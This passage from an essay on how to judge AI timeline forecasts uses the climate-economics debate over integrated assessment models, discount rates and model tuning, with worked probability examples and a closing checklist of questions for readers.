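Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. Nordhaus used values close to those implied by financial markets, with *δ* at 1.5% and *η* at 2. Stern argued on ethical grounds for a *δ* of about zero and set *η* at 1. If consumption grows 2% a year, Nordhaus's discount rate is 5.5% and Stern's is 2%. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years then counts as about $5 today for Nordhaus and $138 for Stern.

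Pindyck also said that the equations for economic damage had no basis in theory or data. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck 2015) compares Nordhaus's equation, in which damage depends on the square of the temperature rise, with a version that uses the cube. If both equations are simplified and adjusted to give a 3% loss of output at three degrees of warming, the squared version gives a loss of 11% at six degrees and the cubed version gives 20%. Exponential and superexponential curves for time horizons have the same problem.

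Some modellers respond to such doubts with Monte Carlo simulations. Pindyck replied that this does not help if the modeller has no basis for choosing the ranges or the equation. He had earlier compared three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that the amount society should pay to prevent warming varied greatly depending on which one he used. A wide spread of simulated dates in an AI timeline model can therefore still be too narrow if every run uses the same doubtful equation.

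Pindyck also worried about how large models look to outsiders. In the early 1970s, the *Limits to Growth* models projected economic decline as the world ran out of resources. According to Pindyck, they consisted of a few simple claims with numbers attached, but people trusted them partly because solving them took a computer. He thought users of integrated assessment models similarly mislead policymakers by presenting guesses as science.

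### The replies from defenders of climate models

The main defence comes from Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*. They accept that the uncertainty is large and will probably persist, but point out that a regulator who ignores the models still has to use some number. When a US transport agency set fuel economy standards in 2006, it left out the value of reducing emissions because it considered that value too uncertain, so it effectively used zero. A court rejected this in 2008 because the evidence showed a range of values and zero was not a reasonable choice.

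Pindyck proposed asking experts directly for the probability of a catastrophic loss and using their answers in a simple calculation. In his example, a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half give an average loss of 7.5%. He argued that the inputs to the large models are already expert opinion, so policymakers might as well ask for the opinions openly.

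Metcalf and Stock doubted that a panel of experts without the models would be an improvement, because outsiders could not reproduce the panel's reasoning and many of the experts would have formed their opinions by working with the same models. They recommended regular updates and outside review of the official estimate. Between 2010 and 2016, for example, the government's central estimate for emissions in 2020 rose from $26 to $42 a ton as the modellers revised their work. Another defender, John Weyant, argued that the uncertainty comes more from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge than from flaws in the models.

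The two sides also disagree about how much the choice of model matters. Pindyck considered it nearly irrelevant, because choosing a discount rate already settles most of the answer. But Metcalf and Stock found striking differences between the three models that the US government used. The government averaged the models with equal weight, pooling 150,000 simulated runs for each discount rate, but no number of runs could show which model was right. The government also did not explain why one model gave consistently lower damage estimates than the others.

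Pindyck's charge applies to timeline models whose main inputs are judgements. It applies less well to the growth of effective compute, because researchers can measure that growth and correct their estimates. The defenders are right that ignoring a model is not neutral, since someone who changes no plans is in effect betting that AI will arrive late. But regulators have to adopt an official number and readers of AI forecasts do not, so the need for a number gives readers no reason to believe a model's date.

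Both sides also value transparency, and Pindyck's alternative is itself a small model. AI 2027 gives a similar reason for publishing its model, that others can then see where the estimates came from and criticise them. This helps readers most when a model is simple enough for them to change an input and understand why the date moves.

### Using data to tune a model and to support it

Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count in its favour. The philosopher John Worrall defends a version of this rule, in which the data can favour one setting of a theory over another but do not support the general theory. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give the example of planets that appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's followers adjusted his theory to fit these movements, but the basic geometry of Copernicus's theory already implied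 them. The movements therefore seem to support Copernicus's theory more.

Steele and Werndl show that the rule is too strict. If it were always correct, METR's trend could not support any growth pattern that a forecaster had fitted to it. The probability that a general model gives to the data is an average over all its possible settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before anyone saw the data. Data used to find the best setting can still raise or lower this average.

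Suppose steady and accelerating growth each have three possible settings, all equally plausible before we see the data. The table shows the probability of the observed data under each setting.

| Growth pattern | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Accelerating | 30% | 3% | 3% | 12% |

The best-tuned version of each pattern fits the data equally well. But averaging across settings favours steady growth by a ratio of 1.7, because accelerating growth fits well at only one setting. A graph of a tuned curve passing through the data is therefore weak evidence by itself. Readers also need to know how many other settings the author could have chosen and how well those would have fitted.

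Worrall's rule holds in some special cases. Steele and Werndl describe two formulas with no random error, each with three adjustable numbers. Three observations fix the numbers in both formulas, and they favour neither formula if every version of both was equally plausible beforehand. A fourth observation of 10 then matches the first formula exactly and contradicts the second, which predicts about 11.1. Measurements of AI are never this exact, but the example shows why new data are so useful for testing a flexible model, since its author cannot have adjusted it to fit them.

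A forecaster who has already raised the probability of superexponential growth because of METR's recent data should not raise it again because of the same data. Past data may also be equally likely under every possible future, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data should not change the forecast, however well a model fits them. For example, a forecaster who expects AI progress to depend on a breakthrough unlike anything since 2019 should learn little about its timing from a curve fitted to those years.

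### Competing advice

People who accept the same criticisms of a model still disagree about what to do with it. titotal advises making plans that work under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that would do serious damage if the forecast were wrong. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz objects that titotal, a physicist, is largely requiring the forecast to meet the standards of a physics model before anyone can use it to make decisions about their lives.

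The advice is good when such a plan exists. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm if AI automates coding by 2028, but is useless otherwise. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of automation by then is above 20%. Someone who believes 31% and someone who believes 50% should both buy it, so they don't need to agree on how much weight the consistency check deserved. If the precaution costs $2 million, the threshold rises to 40% and their disagreement matters. Some choices also have no safe middle course. A student may have to choose between a five-year doctorate and starting work now, and an early date for AI may favour one option and a late date the other.

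In Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's report, Alexander recommends using forecasts for small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He also warns against concluding that everything will probably stay normal just because a forecast might be wrong. Cotra's error in the growth of effective compute made her date too late, while bugs in the first AI 2027 model made its date too early. Readers who know only that a model is unreliable therefore do not know which way to correct it.

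Allowing for errors in both directions mostly widens a forecast's range. If a model predicts a five-year wait and could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the wait might be two and a half years or ten. The median can stay at five years, but the reader should be less surprised by either extreme. But Alexander's advice does not determine how small an update should be. A model that includes a new measurement of growth can justify a large change, while one built from its author's guesses may justify none for a reader who already knew the author's view.

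Lifland defended a stronger response when he discussed the AI 2027 model with its critics. He said it was reasonable to give the model substantial weight in one's own estimate. He starts from his model's output and adjusts it for what he thinks is missing. If a reader's own probability is 20% and the model's is 50%, giving the model half the weight produces 35%, and giving it a tenth produces 23%.

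This procedure works better for Lifland than for most readers, because he chose the inputs to match his beliefs. Readers who disagree with an input should change it before deciding how much weight to give the new output. Adjusting the output afterward can also introduce mistakes, as Lifland's allowance for unknown errors may have. An adjustment for a specific omission is easier to defend, because critics can argue about how large the omission is and whether it makes the date earlier or later.

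A reader could also hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Steele and Werndl give some support for this when they discuss the catch-all, their term for the possibility that none of the models under consideration is right. Nobody can say how probable the data would be under an alternative that nobody has specified. If scientists know almost nothing about the alternatives, the probability of each model is indeterminate too. The reader has the same difficulty estimating how often a false belief would pass the consistency check.

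Suppose a reader can say only that a belief's starting probability is between 20% and 40%, and that a false belief would pass between 40% and 90% of the time. If the belief passes, its probability could be anywhere from 21% to 61%. That whole range is above the 20% threshold for the cheaper precaution, so the reader can buy it without narrowing the estimates. But the range includes values on both sides of the 40% threshold for the more expensive one, so the reader has to find out more or decide without enough evidence to settle the choice.

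Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure in such cases, but the ends of the range are also judgements. If the range is wide enough, almost any result will fit inside it, and the reader can avoid ever changing their mind. Readers can prevent this by stating in advance which evidence would raise the bottom of the range or lower the top.

### Questions to ask about a timeline model

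The order of these questions matters, because the answer to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Which milestone does the model forecast, and is its date a mode, a median or the result of using the median inputs?
2. What date does the author believe, and has that belief moved when the model's output changed?
3. Which input moves the date most, and did anyone measure it?
4. Did the author choose the inputs before seeing the date, and how many other dates would equally defensible inputs have given?
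5. What does the model add for someone who already knows its data, its author's opinion and the earlier models it borrows from?
6. What date does it give with the inputs that the reader finds most plausible?
7. Would the resulting change in belief be large enough to alter a decision?
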